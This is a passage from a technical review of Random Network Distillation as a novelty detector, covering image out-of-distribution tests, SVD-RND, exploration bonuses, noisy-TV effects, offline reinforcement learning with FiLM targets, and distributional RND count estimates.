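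For CIFAR-10 against LSUN, Choi and Chung report 0.941 and Cottier reports 0.580. Resizing may explain the difference. The LSUN images are much larger than 32 by 32 pixels, and shrinking them can leave smooth or jagged edges. When Cottier tested the pixel model on CIFAR-10, its average precision, another measure of detection, ranged from 0.40 to 0.77 depending only on how the unfamiliar images had been resized. Cottier then chose a resizing method similar to the one that probably produced the CIFAR-10 images. If Choi and Chung's method left jagged edges, their RND may have been detecting the resizing.

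### SVD-RND: training against blurred copies

Choi and Chung's repair gives the predictor a second job. They make $b$ blurred copies of each training image, with a different amount of blur for each copy, and give each level of blur its own random target network. The predictor has to copy the original target $g_0$ on sharp images and the other targets on blurred ones. If $B_i(x)$ is the image $x$ at blur level $i$, training minimises

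$$\sum_{x}\Big( \|u(x)-g_0(x)\|^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{b} \|u(B_i(x))-g_i(B_i(x))\|^2 \Big).$$

The score for a new image is still its distance from the original target, $\|u(x)-g_0(x)\|^2$.

Suppose each network has one output. The network $g_0$ returns 0.4 for a sharp photograph and 0.5 for its blurred copy, and $g_1$ returns −0.7 for the blurred copy. A fully trained predictor returns 0.4 for the sharp photograph and −0.7 for the blurred one, so the sharp photograph scores 0 and the blurred one scores $(-0.7-0.5)^2 = 1.44$. Under plain RND, the predictor would probably have returned about 0.5 for the blurred copy, giving it a score close to zero. If the predictor responds to a smooth image of a house number roughly as it does to a blurred photograph, that image's score rises too.

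SVD-RND worked on all twelve pairs. With the threshold set to let 95% of familiar CIFAR-10 images through, plain RND flagged 0.8% of house-number images and SVD-RND flagged 96.9%. The two-way sums are also much better with SVD-RND, at 1.95 for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet and 1.78 for CIFAR-10 and LSUN, so its score depends mainly on the training data.

The comparison somewhat favours SVD-RND, because Choi and Chung chose the amount of blur using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset. An engineer who had such examples could train a classifier to recognise them. They also tested a version that doesn't need these examples. This version measures how evenly an image's singular values are spread, then picks several levels of blur that divide the range of this measure into equal steps. With four levels, the AUROCs for CIFAR-10 were 0.964, 0.987 and 0.988, almost the same as before. For TinyImageNet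 they were 0.984, 0.939 and 0.923, a little lower on the last two. With three levels, those two dropped to 0.831 and 0.814, so the number of levels still has to be chosen carefully.

Even this version assumes that unfamiliar images differ from familiar ones roughly as blurred images do, and that assumption is weak for some datasets. With LSUN as the familiar set, the AUROC against CIFAR-10 was only 0.795. With faces as the familiar set, the AUROC against CIFAR-10 was 0.963 when training used blurred copies, 0.979 with rotated copies, and 0.996 with both. Rotation is useful for faces, which are nearly always upright, but much less so when CIFAR-10 is the familiar set, where it gave only 0.777 against LSUN.

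The type of blur also mattered. Replacing the SVD with ordinary Gaussian blur reduced the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.981 to 0.624, even after tuning. Removing too few singular values also failed, because the predictor couldn't separate the blurred copies from the originals. So SVD-RND is best understood as a detector for particular kinds of difference, which its designer has to anticipate. There is less reason to expect it to detect added noise or a new object in a sharp photograph.

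### RND and current image detectors

Detectors have improved since these tests. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, *Mining the Shadows* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.978 for a detector called G-ODIN, 0.949 for one called CRAFT, and 0.737 for MOS, which did badly on this task. *Catalyst* (2026) reports 0.992. Plain RND's 0.211 and 0.257 with held-out images are far below all of these.

CIFAR-100 is a harder test because its photographs come from the same original collection as those in CIFAR-10 and differ mainly in the objects they show. Several methods in *VOLTA* (2026), which also uses held-out familiar images, score between 0.80 and 0.86, and CRAFT reaches 0.902 in *Mining the Shadows*. RND scores 0.510 in Cottier's benchmark, which is no better than chance. Current methods also scored only slightly above chance when *VOLTA* treated half of the TinyImageNet classes as familiar and the other half as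 unfamiliar. Its own method scored 0.571, and two of the best alternatives scored 0.560 and 0.551.

These comparisons are rough because the networks and training differ. They are also somewhat unfair to RND because most of the current detectors build on a classifier trained with labels, which provide information about which differences between images matter. Neither RND nor SVD-RND uses labels, but SVD-RND's 0.981 against SVHN, or 0.964 without tuning on unfamiliar images, is competitive with the 2026 results. The blurred copies seem to supply some of the information that plain RND lacks.

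Plain RND can also do well on some image datasets. In Zanger's 2026 thesis, its AUROC averaged 0.944 across four unfamiliar datasets. If the four counted equally, none scored below 0.77, so there was no reversal like the one on house numbers. But a user who has only the familiar images can't know in advance whether the unfamiliar ones will be smoother or sharper. The results from CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet suggest that this difference can determine whether RND flags the unfamiliar images or rates them as more familiar than the familiar ones.

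## Reinforcement learning tests: new states and new actions

In reinforcement learning, where RND began, researchers don't label inputs as familiar or unfamiliar beforehand. They usually judge RND by how well an agent performs after training with its error. An agent can succeed even when the error ranks inputs badly, or fail when it ranks them well.

### Exploration as indirect evidence

Burda and colleagues trained some agents on Montezuma's Revenge with the RND error as their only reward. These agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21. An agent acting at random leaves the first room only once every few million steps. The error must therefore have been generally higher in places the agents had rarely visited.

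The number of rooms an agent finds is only indirect evidence about detection, because it also depends on how the agent learns and plans. Agents found more rooms when their training counted the novelty they might reach after a "game over", even though RND scored screens the same way. The best agents, which also received the game's own reward, rarely finished the level, because its last two doors require keys that the player must save by leaving easier doors shut. Agents could make this planning mistake even with a perfect novelty score.

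The number of rooms also doesn't show how often the score raises false alarms, since these do little harm to an exploring agent. Burda and colleagues note that even the error of a network learning to output zero everywhere can work as an exploration bonus, so a score evidently doesn't have to be very good to help an agent explore.

Their record of the prediction error during one episode is closer to a test of detection. The error rose when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object. It rose most when the agent picked up a torch for the first time, and less at rare events that the agent had already experienced several times. One episode can't show how often detection fails, however, and later work is less favourable. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) found that RND detects large changes in a game's state but can barely detect small ones. The prediction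 error also isn't a count of visits, and *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes that the rate at which it falls with repeated visits is not well defined.

### Noisy televisions

A television showing static can still attract an RND agent, even though the target network is deterministic, because almost every frame is new. The bonus fades only once the predictor has learned to match the target's outputs on static in general.

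The earlier formula for linear networks gives a rough idea of how long that takes. In a linear network, the error on a new frame depends only on the part of the frame that lies outside the span of the training frames. A game screen of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 dimensions, and each frame of independent noise adds one dimension to the span. After training on $n$ such frames, the average fraction of the error left on a new one is

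$$1 - \frac{n}{7{,}056}.$$

Static keeps 86% of its prediction error after 1,000 frames and half after 3,528, whereas a screen that never changes loses all its error after one. A nonlinear predictor may need more or fewer frames, but the calculation shows how static can stay rewarding for a long time even though the target is deterministic.

Other kinds of randomness cause RND less trouble. In Burda and colleagues' experiments, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of the one it had just chosen. They also trained agents with a bonus based on predicting features of the next screen. On Montezuma's Revenge, such an agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms because it could never predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary. An RND agent with the same type of policy network did much better. In this case, chance only decides which of two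 familiar screens comes next, and RND gives both a low error.

Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, compared several kinds of noise in a small maze. The agent saw only a 5-by-5 window around itself, and its only reward was its bonus. The researchers counted how many of four markers the agent reached, using three runs per setting.

| Noise | Result for RND |
|---|---|
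| None | Reached all four markers, then lost interest as the bonus vanished |
| Blocks that moved at random | Still explored the whole maze |
| Static over a random quarter of frames | Explored less |
| Static whenever the agent chose to do nothing | Explored far less |

The moving blocks have few possible positions, so the predictor soon learns them all. Static varies much more, and Jarrett and colleagues suggest that the predictor may never learn to match the target well on it. When static appears at random, the agent still sees the clean maze three-quarters of the time, whatever it does, but when an action triggers the static, the agent can keep choosing that action and see little else.

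A newer test gives a similar result, but the cause is less clear. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) used MountainCar, a simulation in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They added an action that freezes the car and replaces its observed position and velocity with random numbers between −1 and 1. They then divided the possible states into 100 cells. Over five runs, the RND agent visited an average of 45.5% of the cells without the extra action and 28.0% with it.

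Attraction to noise may explain only part of this drop. An agent that sets the extra control at random freezes the car about half the time, which would reduce coverage even if the agent weren't drawn to noise. The random readings also include positions the car hasn't reached yet, so the predictor may learn to match the target's output at those positions before the car arrives. RND also did poorly without noise, while an ensemble of networks that predict the next state covered 91.2% of the cells. With noise, the ensemble's coverage fell to 61.0%, a relative drop of 33%, compared with 38% for RND.

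Hou and colleagues propose rewarding the agent for improvements in its predictions instead of for errors. Static is random, so the agent's predictions of it soon stop improving and the reward disappears. Their method covered 76.5% of the cells without noise and 67.0% with it. On Montezuma's Revenge, it began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

### Why an offline agent needs to recognise unfamiliar actions

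In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset of past behaviour and can't try anything out. A value network, written $Q(s,a)$, estimates the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Its estimates can be far too high for actions that the data don't cover. The policy then learns to choose those actions, and the agent gets no new experience that would correct the mistake.

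Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, proposed turning the exploration bonus around and subtracting it. If a recorded action earned reward $r$ and led to state $s'$, the value network learns to predict

$$r + \gamma\,\big(Q(s',a') - \alpha\, b(s',a')\big).$$

Here $a'$ is the action the policy would take next, $b$ is the novelty score, $\alpha$ sets the weight of $b$, and $\gamma$, which is slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Subtracting $b$ directly from $r$ would have little effect in practice, because $r$ is the reward for a recorded action, whose novelty should be close to zero, while the policy's next action may not be in the data.

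Suppose the data cover one action in $s'$, with an estimated value of 20, and the value network wrongly assigns 50 to an action they don't cover. Without the penalty, the policy prefers the uncovered action. With $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the error then spreads to the previous step, where the value network learns to predict 50.5. If the weighted novelty score of the uncovered action is 40, the penalty reduces its value to 10. The policy then prefers the covered action, and the prediction for the previous step becomes 20.8.

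This use requires RND to score a state and an action together. The state may be familiar even when the action is unlike any in the data for that state. The simplest design concatenates the two lists of numbers, joining them end to end, and gives the result to both networks.

### A failed detection test and its repeat

Rezaeifar and colleagues tested whether RND could separate dataset actions from others. For walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, they took the recorded states and replaced the recorded actions in three ways:

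- with random actions;
- with the recorded actions plus random noise of various sizes; and
- with recorded actions shuffled among the states.

Rezaeifar and colleagues found that the histograms of the RND error barely differed between real and replaced actions. An autoencoder that reconstructed the action from the state and a compressed code separated the two kinds of action much better, so the researchers used it for their agent instead. They suggested that RND might suit images and discrete actions, since random networks are known to compute meaningful features from images, but that it might not extend easily to continuous control.

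Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) repeated the walker2d test in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* and got a very different result. Their RND also used concatenation, with four-layer networks for both target and predictor. It separated dataset actions from random and noisy ones about as well as disagreement among 25 trained value networks did. The one difference they found between the earlier team's published code and their own was that the earlier predictor had two fewer layers than its target.

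That could well explain the failure, since a predictor that is too small has a high error even on its training data. Suppose a predictor of adequate size has an average error of 0.01 on dataset actions and 0.4 on random ones. If a smaller predictor's lack of capacity adds 1 to both, the errors become 1.01 and 1.4. The average error on random actions is then only about 1.4 times that on dataset actions, down from 40 times, and ordinary variation between inputs can make the histograms overlap.

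The explanation is unconfirmed because Rezaeifar and colleagues didn't publish the RND settings behind their results. The released code may differ from what they ran, and Nikulin and colleagues draw no definite conclusion. One way to test the explanation would be to remove two layers from a working predictor and see whether the failure returns.

The repeat also left out the shuffled actions, the hardest of the three kinds to detect. Suppose a walking robot always bends its knee in one half of its stride and straightens it in the other. Shuffling can put a bend where the robot should straighten its knee. Both movements are common in the data, so a detector has to relate the action to the state to notice the error. A detector that ignored the state could still flag random actions if they were unlike anything the robot does during its stride. The repeat therefore shows that RND can detect strange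 actions, but not whether it can detect ordinary actions in the wrong state.

### How large the predictor should be

Ciosek and colleagues recommend a predictor larger than the target, or at least comparable in size, so that training can reduce the error on the training data to zero. Like Burda and colleagues, they gave the predictor extra layers. Nikulin and colleagues instead made the two networks similar in size. On tasks where the input is a short list of readings, they had found that larger predictors sometimes matched the target on unfamiliar inputs too.

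The two recommendations address opposite faults: high errors on familiar inputs and low errors on unfamiliar ones. The type of input may determine which fault is more likely. Most new images are far from any training image, as in the CIFAR-10 tests, but walker2d has only 17 state readings and 6 action values, and its datasets contain at least hundreds of thousands of examples. The agent with 44 readings described at the start, whose predictor matched the target almost immediately, fits the same pattern. So does a linear predictor that recovers its target's exact weights.

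This reading is plausible, but the evidence is scattered and doesn't establish a rule. Nikulin and colleagues mention the problem with larger predictors as an observation from their own tuning, without measurements. A low training error shows that the predictor is large enough, but not whether it is too large. Checking that requires examples known to be unfamiliar, such as dataset actions with added noise.

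### A score that detects but is hard to minimise

An RND score that detected unfamiliar inputs well didn't produce a good agent. When Nikulin and colleagues added the score to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trains a policy alongside value networks, the agent performed worse than CQL, an established offline method that uses no ensemble.

The researchers suspected that the policy couldn't find the actions with low error. This kind of policy proposes one action instead of comparing every possible action. Training then moves the proposal a little in the direction that most improves its value minus a novelty penalty based on the error. To guide the policy to familiar actions, the error therefore has to decrease toward them from wherever the current proposal is.

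To test this, they removed the value networks and trained the policy only to reduce the RND error, apart from a small bonus for keeping its actions varied. If the method worked, the error on the policy's actions should have fallen to the level of the dataset actions, and the policy's actions should have moved towards those in the data. They tested several designs for the target on three simulated robots. For every design but one, the error stayed much too high, and in some cases the policy's actions moved away from those in the data.

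A one-dimensional example shows how detection can succeed while minimisation fails. Suppose that, in some state, the only action in the data is $a = 0$ and the error is

$$e(a) = a^2 + \sin^2(5a).$$

The error is 0 at the recorded action and at least 0.24 at every action more than 0.1 away, so a threshold of 0.2 would separate the recorded action from all of those. But the error also has a local minimum of 0.38 at about $a = 0.60$. A policy that starts at $a = 0.8$ and takes small steps that reduce the error stops there and never reaches the recorded action.

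An even simpler case is a score of exactly 0 on every action the data cover and 1 on all others. Its AUROC is 1, but it is flat almost everywhere, so it gives the policy no direction to move in. AUROC compares scores at chosen inputs, but gradient descent follows the slope along the path between them. Rezaeifar and colleagues originally asked whether RND separates dataset actions from others, which concerns only how the scores compare.

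### Feature-wise linear modulation

The design that worked uses feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM) in the target. With concatenation, the state and the action enter the first layer together, and each unit there adds up contributions from both. With FiLM, the main network receives only the action and computes a list of hidden values $h$. A separate layer turns the state into two lists, $\gamma(s)$ and $\beta(s)$, which rescale and shift the hidden values:

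$$\gamma(s)\odot h + \beta(s).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the lists item by item, and this $\gamma$ is unrelated to the discount above. If $h = (0.5, -1)$, $\gamma(s) = (2, 0.1)$ and $\beta(s) = (0, 1)$, the result is $(1, 0.9)$. In another state, this step might erase the same action's first value and double its second. Nikulin and colleagues applied it in the target just before the last hidden layer's nonlinearity. All the weights involved are random and fixed, as in any RND target.

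With a FiLM target, the policy reduced the error and learned to reproduce the dataset's actions. This result partly makes up for the lack of a test with shuffled actions. The policy could learn the right action for each state only from the RND error, so the error must have depended on how well the action fit the state.

The reason FiLM helps is less certain. Nikulin and colleagues built a toy problem with four states, each with its recorded actions in a different corner of a square. They plotted the direction in which the error fell fastest at points across the square. With concatenation in the target, the directions were erratic and pointed to the correct corner only from close by, while with FiLM they changed smoothly and pointed to the correct corner from everywhere. Nikulin and colleagues suppose that something similar happens in larger problems but don't claim to have shown it. Targets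 that multiplied state and action values together in every layer did about as well as FiLM in the test without value networks, but needed more computation.

The predictor's design matters too. Nikulin and colleagues kept FiLM fixed in the target and trained full agents with four kinds of predictor on six datasets, using three runs each. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert policy gets 100.

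| How the predictor combines state and action | Average score | Hopper, medium-expert data | Walker2d, medium-replay data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 89.6 | 71.5 | 90.3 |
| Gating | 67.3 | 59.3 | 87.5 |
| Bilinear | 99.9 | 110.3 | 88.3 |
| FiLM | 95.0 | 102.7 | 75.7 |

Gating multiplies features of the action by numbers between 0 and 1 that the state determines. A bilinear layer uses products of individual state and action values. The bilinear layer had the best average, and Nikulin and colleagues chose it for their final method, but the order varies between datasets, and plain concatenation did best on the last one in the table. The table doesn't show how much FiLM contributes to the target, because every variant used the same target. Evidence of FiLM's contribution comes from the test without value networks and from a separate comparison in which the final design clearly beat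 concatenation in both networks.

The finished RND agent averaged 85.2 over 18 datasets of simulated walking robots. CQL averaged 73.6, and SAC-N, which can need up to 500 value networks, averaged 84.4. In a speed test, the RND agent trained in about 20 minutes, while SAC-N with 500 networks took seven hours. So RND can replace a large ensemble in this role, at least when it is well tuned.

The need for tuning is a limitation. Nikulin and colleagues tried 11 values of the weight $\alpha$ on each of these datasets and kept the best. The best values ranged from 0.1 to 25, even though they had already divided the RND error by its running standard deviation to make it comparable between tasks. Differences in the size of the rewards may explain part of this range, but an engineer still couldn't reuse one task's weight on another. Nikulin and colleagues estimate that satisfactory results require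 testing at least five trained policies in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

Work from 2026 has not separated detection from ease of minimisation either. Jeong and colleagues' random cosine targets, described earlier, changed both how the target measures similarity and how smoothly it varies, so any gain in the agents' success could come from better detection, slopes that are easier to follow, or both.

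### Using the error to label data

A policy doesn't have to follow the error's slope if RND scores only recorded behaviour. Chaudhary and Behera (2025), in *From Novelty to Imitation*, use RND in this way to supply rewards for datasets that have none. They train the predictor on the state changes in one expert rollout and then score every state change in a larger dataset. For walking robots, a change with RND error $e$ gets the reward

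$$10\exp(-5e).$$

An error of 0 gives a reward of 10, an error of 0.2 gives 3.7, and an error of 1 gives 0.07. An ordinary offline algorithm then learns from the labelled data. *Random Expert Distillation* (2019) had used a similar formula, but it trained its predictor on the expert's states and actions together.

Over nine datasets of walking robots, Chaudhary and Behera's agents scored a total of 733.2. The same offline algorithm scored 692.4 with the true rewards, and a policy trained by imitation alone scored 666.2. The labels are clearly useful, but imitation achieved most of the score without them. Chaudhary and Behera also used the rollout with the highest true reward in each dataset as the expert, so a user with no rewards would need another way to identify good behaviour.

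Chaudhary and Behera try to justify the labels with a theorem that the average error over the whole dataset exceeds the average error on expert behaviour. They assume, among other things, that the error exceeds the expert average on some part of the non-expert data. This is already close to the conclusion, but the conclusion still doesn't follow. Suppose half the dataset resembles the expert and has an average error of 0.5. In the other half, one state change in ten has an error of 2 and the rest have an error of 0. The assumptions hold, but the other half averages only 0.2 and the whole dataset 0.35, which is below the expert average. The proof doesn't account for very low errors on non-expert behaviour, like those on house numbers when RND had trained on photographs of animals and vehicles.

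## Tests of corrections that use several target networks

An ordinary RND score depends on a single random draw of the target network, and an unlucky draw can give an unfamiliar input a low error. One remedy is to draw several targets, which can each have their own predictor or all share one.

### Averaging over separate pairs

Ciosek and colleagues train $B$ separate target-predictor pairs on the same data. They average the pairs' errors, add a multiple of their spread and subtract the noise variance they assume in the data:

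$$\bar e(x) + \beta\, s(x) - \sigma^2 .$$

Here $\bar e$ is the average error, $s$ is the standard deviation of the $B$ errors, $\beta$ is a weight the user chooses, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Suppose three pairs have errors of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on some input. Their average is 0.6 and their standard deviation is 0.1, so with $\beta = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.05$ the score is 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.65. Adding the standard deviation provides a safety margin in case the three targets happen to give a low average.

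Of these three steps, probably only the averaging improves the ranking of inputs. Subtracting the same noise variance from every score doesn't change their order. In the infinite-width theory, the standard deviation of a pair's error is a fixed fraction of its mean (12.5% with 128 heads), so the spread term raises every score by roughly the same percentage. Averaging ten such pairs cuts the random variation from 12.5% to 4%.

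Averaging over more pairs doesn't change the expected error, though. If house numbers have a lower expected error than photographs of horses, more pairs only make RND more likely to wrongly rank the house numbers as more familiar. Even in the original CIFAR-10 test, going from one pair to ten raised the AUROC against house numbers only from 0.95 to 0.97. Using ten pairs also requires training ten predictors, which removes much of RND's computational advantage over an ensemble.

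### One predictor with many targets

Yang and colleagues' method, distributional RND, uses one predictor with $N$ target networks. They designed it to fix two faults in RND's exploration bonus. The first is that RND's error differs between states before training, even though the agent has seen none of them. The second is that the error after training doesn't reflect how often the agent has visited each state.

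Uneven starting errors can also cause the detector to miss unfamiliar inputs. Training changes the error little at inputs far from the training data, so an unfamiliar input that starts with a small error may keep it and be mistaken for a familiar one.

Each time a state $x$ comes up in training, the algorithm picks one of the targets at random and trains the predictor towards that target's output. The predictor can't match all the targets at once. Minimising the squared error drives it towards the average of the outputs drawn so far, so after $n$ visits and ideal training it returns

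$$u_n(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(x),$$

where $c_i(x)$ is the output drawn on visit $i$. As $n$ grows, this approaches $\mu(x)$, the average output of all $N$ targets. The first score is the squared distance from that average, $\|u(x)-\mu(x)\|^2$. The second is an estimate of the number of visits.

### Starting errors

For a linear network whose weights have variance $\sigma^2$, the expected value of the first score before training is

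$$\left(1+\frac{1}{N}\right)\sigma^2\|x\|^2 .$$

In the factor $1 + 1/N$, the 1 comes from the predictor's random start and the $1/N$ comes from the average of the targets. With one target, the starting error is that of ordinary RND, $2\sigma^2\|x\|^2$. Ten targets lower the factor from 2 to 1.1, and infinitely many would lower it to 1, so extra targets can at most halve the error. They lower it by the same proportion for every input, so larger inputs still start with larger errors. The change may not affect the agent at all, because the algorithm normalises the bonuses before it trains the policy.

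Yang and colleagues nevertheless measured a large improvement with small ReLU networks on 100 random datasets, where the states were points in a square. They compared the bonuses with a perfectly even distribution using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Before training, the divergence averaged 0.0377 for RND (with a spread of 0.0248) and 0.0070 for distributional RND (with a spread of 0.0063). The first score alone also reached 0.0070.

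The linear formula can't explain this. A KL divergence compares distributions that each sum to 1, so a factor common to all states cancels. A possible explanation is that the predictor had one more layer than the targets, which may have made its starting output vary less across the square. Suppose the predictor contributes 1 to the expected error everywhere, while a single target contributes 1 at one state and 3 at another. RND's errors are then 2 and 4. With ten targets, the scores are a much more even 1.1 and 1.3.

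### Estimating the number of visits

Take a single head, and let $B_2(x)$ be the average of the targets' squared outputs. The variance of the targets' outputs is then $B_2-\mu^2$. Averaging $n$ independent draws divides this variance by $n$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[u_n^2] = \mu^2 + \frac{B_2-\mu^2}{n}.$$

Rearranging gives a quantity that averages exactly $1/n$:

$$y = \frac{u_n^2-\mu^2}{B_2-\mu^2}.$$

Suppose there are two targets, which return 1 and 3 for a state the agent has visited four times. Then $\mu = 2$, $B_2 = 5$ and the variance is 1, so $y = u_4^2 - 4$.

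| Predictor's output | Probability | Estimate $y$ | Squared distance from $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | −3 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 4/16 | −1.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 4/16 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 5 | 1 |

The estimate averages 1/4, as Yang and colleagues prove it should. But it is zero or negative 11 times out of 16, and its standard deviation is 2.02, about eight times the quantity it estimates.

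The last column also averages 1/4. It is never negative, and its standard deviation is only 0.31. The reason is that

$$u_n^2-\mu^2 = (u_n-\mu)^2 + 2\mu(u_n-\mu),$$

and the final term averages zero, so it adds nothing except noise.

An earlier method avoids this term because its targets average zero. In *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023) flip a set of coins each time the agent visits a state and record each result as 1 or −1. A network learns to predict the flips from the state. Its best prediction is their average, and the square of an average of $n$ flips has an expected value of $1/n$. Distributional RND reduces to this coin-flip network if the only targets are the constants 1 and −1 and the first score has zero weight. Lobel and colleagues also prove that coin flips give a less noisy estimate of $1/n$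 than any other distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, which shares several authors with the distributional RND paper, removes the extra term differently. It uses one target network, adds fresh normal noise to the network's output at each visit, and scores a state by the squared distance in the last column, divided by the noise variance. With 512 heads, the number it uses for images, the ideal estimate has a standard deviation of 6% of $1/n$. Without noise, the method becomes ordinary RND.

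### Taking the square root

Exploration bonuses usually follow $1/\sqrt{n}$, so Yang and colleagues use $\sqrt{y}$ as the second score. The square root is undefined when $y$ is negative, and the paper doesn't mention a remedy. ADIN Lab's *Source code for objectrl.models.drnd* (2025), an independent reimplementation, takes the absolute value of the ratio, restricts it to between 0.001 and 1, takes the square root and averages over the heads. According to a comment in the code, the restriction is an undocumented feature of the original code, which sometimes averages before taking the root and sometimes after.

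With this fix, the score always exists but is no longer unbiased. In the example, four of the five possible estimates become 1, and the zero becomes 0.001. The average score is

$$\tfrac{10}{16}\times 1 + \tfrac{6}{16}\times 0.032 \approx 0.64,$$

while $1/\sqrt{4}$ is 0.5. Someone who converted 0.64 back into a count would get about 2.5 visits instead of 4.

The mismatch grows with the number of visits. The noise term $2\mu(u_n-\mu)$ averages zero, but its average absolute value shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the score falls roughly as $n^{-1/4}$. With targets of 1 and 3, a state visited 10,000 times would score about 0.16 instead of 0.01. The lower limit of 0.001 also keeps every score above 0.032, the correct value for 1,000 visits. The score still tends to fall as visits accumulate, so it can rank states by count, but differences between heavily visited states become small. The distortion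 is milder when the targets' average is close to zero.

The derivation also assumes one draw per visit. ADIN Lab's code draws one target for each training batch, so a stored state gets a new draw every time training reuses it. After ten passes through the data, a state visited four times has had 40 draws, and an ideal predictor would give an estimate near 1/40. With enough passes, the estimate for every stored state approaches zero. Lobel and colleagues store each visit's coin flips and reuse them, so extra training doesn't add draws.

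### Inputs the predictor has never seen

The proof that $y$ averages $1/n$ doesn't cover $n = 0$, where there are no draws to average and $1/n$ is undefined. The score of an unseen input depends on how the predictor generalises, which no result about counts describes.

This gap is serious for a detector because almost every photograph or camera image it receives is new, so $n$ is zero for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. A perfect count would be zero for both a new photograph of a horse and a new photograph of a house number. Text has a similar problem. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses a coin-flip network to estimate how often a language model's training has covered a prompt and response. Long responses rarely repeat word for word, so the estimate has to come mostly from generalisation.

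Lobel and colleagues report that the coin-flip network's bonus tends to be close to 0 on a state very different from the training states, as if the agent had visited it very many times. They correct this by adding the output of a frozen random network, scaled so that its square averages 1. If the trainable part returns 0 on a new state, the bonus is then about 1, the same as after one visit. On familiar states, the trainable part has to learn to cancel the frozen one. This is close to RND's task of copying a random network, so the method still handles unseen states using the mechanism that counting was meant to improve on.

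Distributional RND has a similar default. If the predictor starts with weights from the same distribution as the targets, $y$ averages roughly 1 before training, so an input that training doesn't affect will look as if the agent had seen it once. But the average of $N$ frozen networks is a fixed function, and a predictor that learns to copy it everywhere gives every input a first score of zero, just as a straight line fitted through two points does in ordinary RND.

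The method in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* may be more prone to this fault. In the paper's tests, agents did best when the mean of the target's output was 1, which the paper attributes to unseen states starting with a bonus near 1. But if the mean is 1 for every state, the predictor only has to learn a constant. It could then output 1 for unfamiliar states too, which would make their bonus zero.

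### Comparing the scores with true counts

Yang and colleagues compared the trained networks' bonuses with $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the same kind of two-dimensional data. The KL divergence averaged 0.0946 (spread 0.0409) for RND and 0.0476 (spread 0.0389) for distributional RND. They call the spreads variances, but these are presumably standard deviations. Distributional RND was clearly better on average, but the spreads are large enough that RND may well have matched the counts better on some of the datasets.

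In a separate table that reports the parts of the score, the count estimate alone had a divergence of 0.0396, and the full score had 0.0524. The full score gives the distance from the targets' average a weight of 0.9 and the count estimate a weight of 0.1. By the end of training, the distance is about 100 times smaller than the count estimate, so it contributes only 0.009 for every 0.1 from the count estimate. The balance between them shifts during training even though the weights stay fixed.

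In another test, the data had 100 categories, with the first appearing once, the second twice, and so on. Distributional RND's scores followed these frequencies more closely than RND's did. Each category was a list of 100 numbers with a single 1 and the rest 0, so no two categories shared a feature. Such data suit counting, but the test doesn't measure how the score generalises between similar images.

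Lobel and colleagues tested an agent on a 42-by-42 grid, which it saw as an 84-by-84-pixel image, and recorded the true number of visits, $n$, to each state. After 100,000 steps, the coin-flip network's bonus was close to $1/\sqrt{n}$. RND's error was generally higher for rarely visited states, but it varied far more between states with the same count and fell too steeply for the most visited ones. This is good evidence that the RND error is a poor estimate of visit counts even when it works as a bonus.

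More accurate counts made little difference to the agents' performance. In the standard version of the grid, agents with the coin-flip bonus and agents with RND performed about equally well. The coin-flip agents gained an advantage when the researchers replaced more of the chosen actions with random ones. The two methods also performed similarly on Montezuma's Revenge until the researchers added more randomness.

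### Results in games and simulated robots

Yang and colleagues report that distributional RND beat RND on Montezuma's Revenge and two other games, averaged over five runs, and on most of their simulated robot tasks. It also beat the coin-flip network, but that comparison was not entirely fair. They left out the part of the coin-flip method that trains more often on rare states, because their learning algorithm did not store past experience. Lobel and colleagues had found that this part makes the counts more accurate.

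*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* gives exact scores for all three methods on 12 tasks. Four of them are:

| Task | RND | Distributional RND | Random distribution distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 5,494 | 6,829 | 8,239 |
| Private Eye | 3,318 | 6,057 | 11,223 |
| Gravitar | 3,130 | 3,875 | 3,342 |
| Pushing an object with a robot arm | 0 | 122 | 192 |

Distributional RND scored higher than RND on all 12 tasks, and the newer method beat distributional RND on ten, losing on Gravitar and tying on one robot task. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because the paper gives a standard error of exactly 0.0 for many results, including those of RND and distributional RND on Montezuma's Revenge, which is hard to believe for an average over 100 episodes. The two teams also overlap, so this isn't an independent replication. Other researchers have started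 using distributional RND as a baseline. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) does so on nine tasks, but comparing distributional RND with some other exploration method doesn't show whether the extra targets help.

In offline reinforcement learning, the distributional agent averaged 86.0 over the 18 datasets of simulated walking robots, 3.4 points above the 82.6 that Yang and colleagues list for the RND agent. They took the RND figure from a later paper by the four researchers who built the RND agent. The original paper, by Nikulin and colleagues, reported 85.2, which would reduce the lead to 0.8 points.

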